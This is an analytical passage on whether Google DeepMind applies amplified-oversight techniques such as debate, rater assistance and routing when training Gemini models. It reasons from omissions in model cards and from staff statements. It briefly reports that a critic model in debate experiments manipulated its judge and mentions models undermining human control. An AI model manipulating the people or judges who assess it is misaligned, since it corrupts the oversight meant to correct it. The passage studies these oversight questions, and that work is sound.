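A reader might start with a 50 per cent probability that Google used a method. If there was an 80 per cent chance that Google would mention the method if it had used it, silence lowers the reader's probability to 17 per cent. If the chance of a mention was 40 per cent, silence lowers the probability to 38 per cent, and if it was 5 per cent, only to 49 per cent.

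For the model cards, m is probably low. The list of safety measures in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card begins with "include, but are not limited to". A card can also omit central parts of a method that Google has already made public. In the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card, Google DeepMind names reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback but does not explain the reward model or the rubrics, both of which Google had described in a technical report less than two months earlier.

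The June 2025 report deserves more weight because Google explains in it where prompts come from, how it samples answers and how people compare them. If raters saw an AI critique, Google could have said so in a few more words. Here m might be near the middle of its range, though Google also left out which model served as the Critic.

Silence in several documents is not necessarily strong evidence. Suppose m is 30 per cent for one card. Silence in six independent cards would then lower the probability from 50 to about 11 per cent. But five of the six cards leading from Gemini 3.8 Flash back to Gemini 3 Pro refer the reader to an earlier card for the training data, so the six are closer to one card, and the probability falls only to 41 per cent. Google's training-data summary of July 2026 also reuses earlier wording, describing the post-training data with the same three categories as the Gemini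 3 Pro card.

The reports' silence is better evidence that Google has not trained Gemini through debate than that it has not corrected a reward model's preference for long answers. Training Gemini through debate would be a notable achievement, and Google has publicised smaller ones, such as using Gemini 2.0 to critique its own responses. Correcting for length would be routine engineering that few people would think to announce.

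### What staff have told outsiders

The most informative statements date from August 2024, when members of the AGI safety team described their recent work and answered questions about it. Separate teams studied amplified oversight and trained current Gemini models for safety. Both belonged to an organisation led by Anca Dragan, a co-author of the April 2025 paper. The division between them was not strict, and some projects aimed at safety practices that could be tested immediately.

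One member of the AGI safety team said that other teams did most of Google DeepMind's practical safety work, although the AGI safety team had contributed. The company usually did not publish this work, mainly because it consisted of putting existing research techniques into practice, which rarely leads to a paper. The staff member gave automated red teaming as an example and did not mention rater assistance or debate.

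The same person saw some value in applying research early, both for the practical feedback and because the team would eventually have to put its research into practice. But they did not want this to become the team's main activity while models were "still not that capable", and guessed that focusing on it exclusively would make research progress about ten times slower. This suggests that much of the research was not yet in use in August 2024, though some of it may have been.

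The team reported one transfer of work to other Google teams, which were continuing research on detecting false answers by checking whether a model's responses are consistent. Sebastian Farquhar, another co-author of the April 2025 paper, had led that research. The technique could help a judge estimate its own uncertainty, as in the seventh aim, but the team did not link it to judges or to Gemini's training.

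In its debate research, the team was training language models to imitate human judges because this made experiments faster. It expected to use people as judges when aligning a model in practice. It could conceivably use language models instead, but would first want to see "significantly more validation" of them.

By 2026 the expectation had changed, and Kenton and colleagues forecast that AI systems would supply the rewards, though they did not claim that Gemini's developers used debate. Their next step was to study debate on tasks without clear answers, possibly using a more powerful model as a substitute for known correct answers during testing.

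None of these statements confirms or rules out the use of rater assistance, item-level routing or debate in post-training any named Gemini model.

### Four explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation for why some methods are missing from the Gemini reports is that Google has not used them. This is plausible because the research and Gemini teams are separate. It is most convincing for debate. In 2026 the researchers were still reporting results only on competition mathematics, and they described the wider benefits as potential. If Google had already trained Gemini through debate, they would probably have had broader results to discuss. The explanation is less convincing for rater assistance, which requires changing the rater's screen but no new form of reinforcement learning.

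**Google may use some of these methods without having published that it does.** The August 2024 remark about unpublished practical work directly supports this possibility. Google's refusal to give Stanford its rater instructions is also consistent with it, though a company might withhold instructions that contain nothing unusual. The explanation best fits modest changes, such as showing search results to raters or adjusting for length. It fits debate training less well, because that is the sort of work that gets written up as a paper, and Google DeepMind has published one about it as research.

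**Google considers them unready.** The experiments give good reason for caution: raters over-relied on AI verdicts, routing helped little outside fact-checking, and the critic in debate training manipulated its judge. But Google put the Critic into Gemini's reward without publishing any validation of its grades. Either Google had private evidence that the Critic was good enough, or it applied a lower standard than its AGI safety team had wanted for debate judges in 2024. Either way, a lack of published proof that a method works doesn't reliably indicate that Google has held it back.

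**Google may not need amplified oversight yet.** Google has increasingly emphasised verifiable rewards, which make amplified oversight unnecessary on some tasks. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its capability levels for misalignment. But those levels concern a model's ability to undermine human control, and a model can fall well below them while still giving answers that raters cannot assess.

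The April 2025 paper casts doubt on this explanation. Shah and colleagues wrote that AI systems had recently begun to produce outputs that are hard to understand for non-experts, people short of time, and sometimes experts. They cited a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Such questions come with answer keys, so a developer can train on them without better raters, but a user's question about a new experiment or an unusual contract has no answer key.

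Different explanations may apply to different methods. Google may consider debate unready, correct for length without announcing it, and see no need for routing where verifiable rewards already work. Judging by the dates and the researchers' own descriptions, Google had probably not used debate to train a released Gemini model by August 2026. For help given to raters, the published evidence does not strongly favour any of the four explanations.
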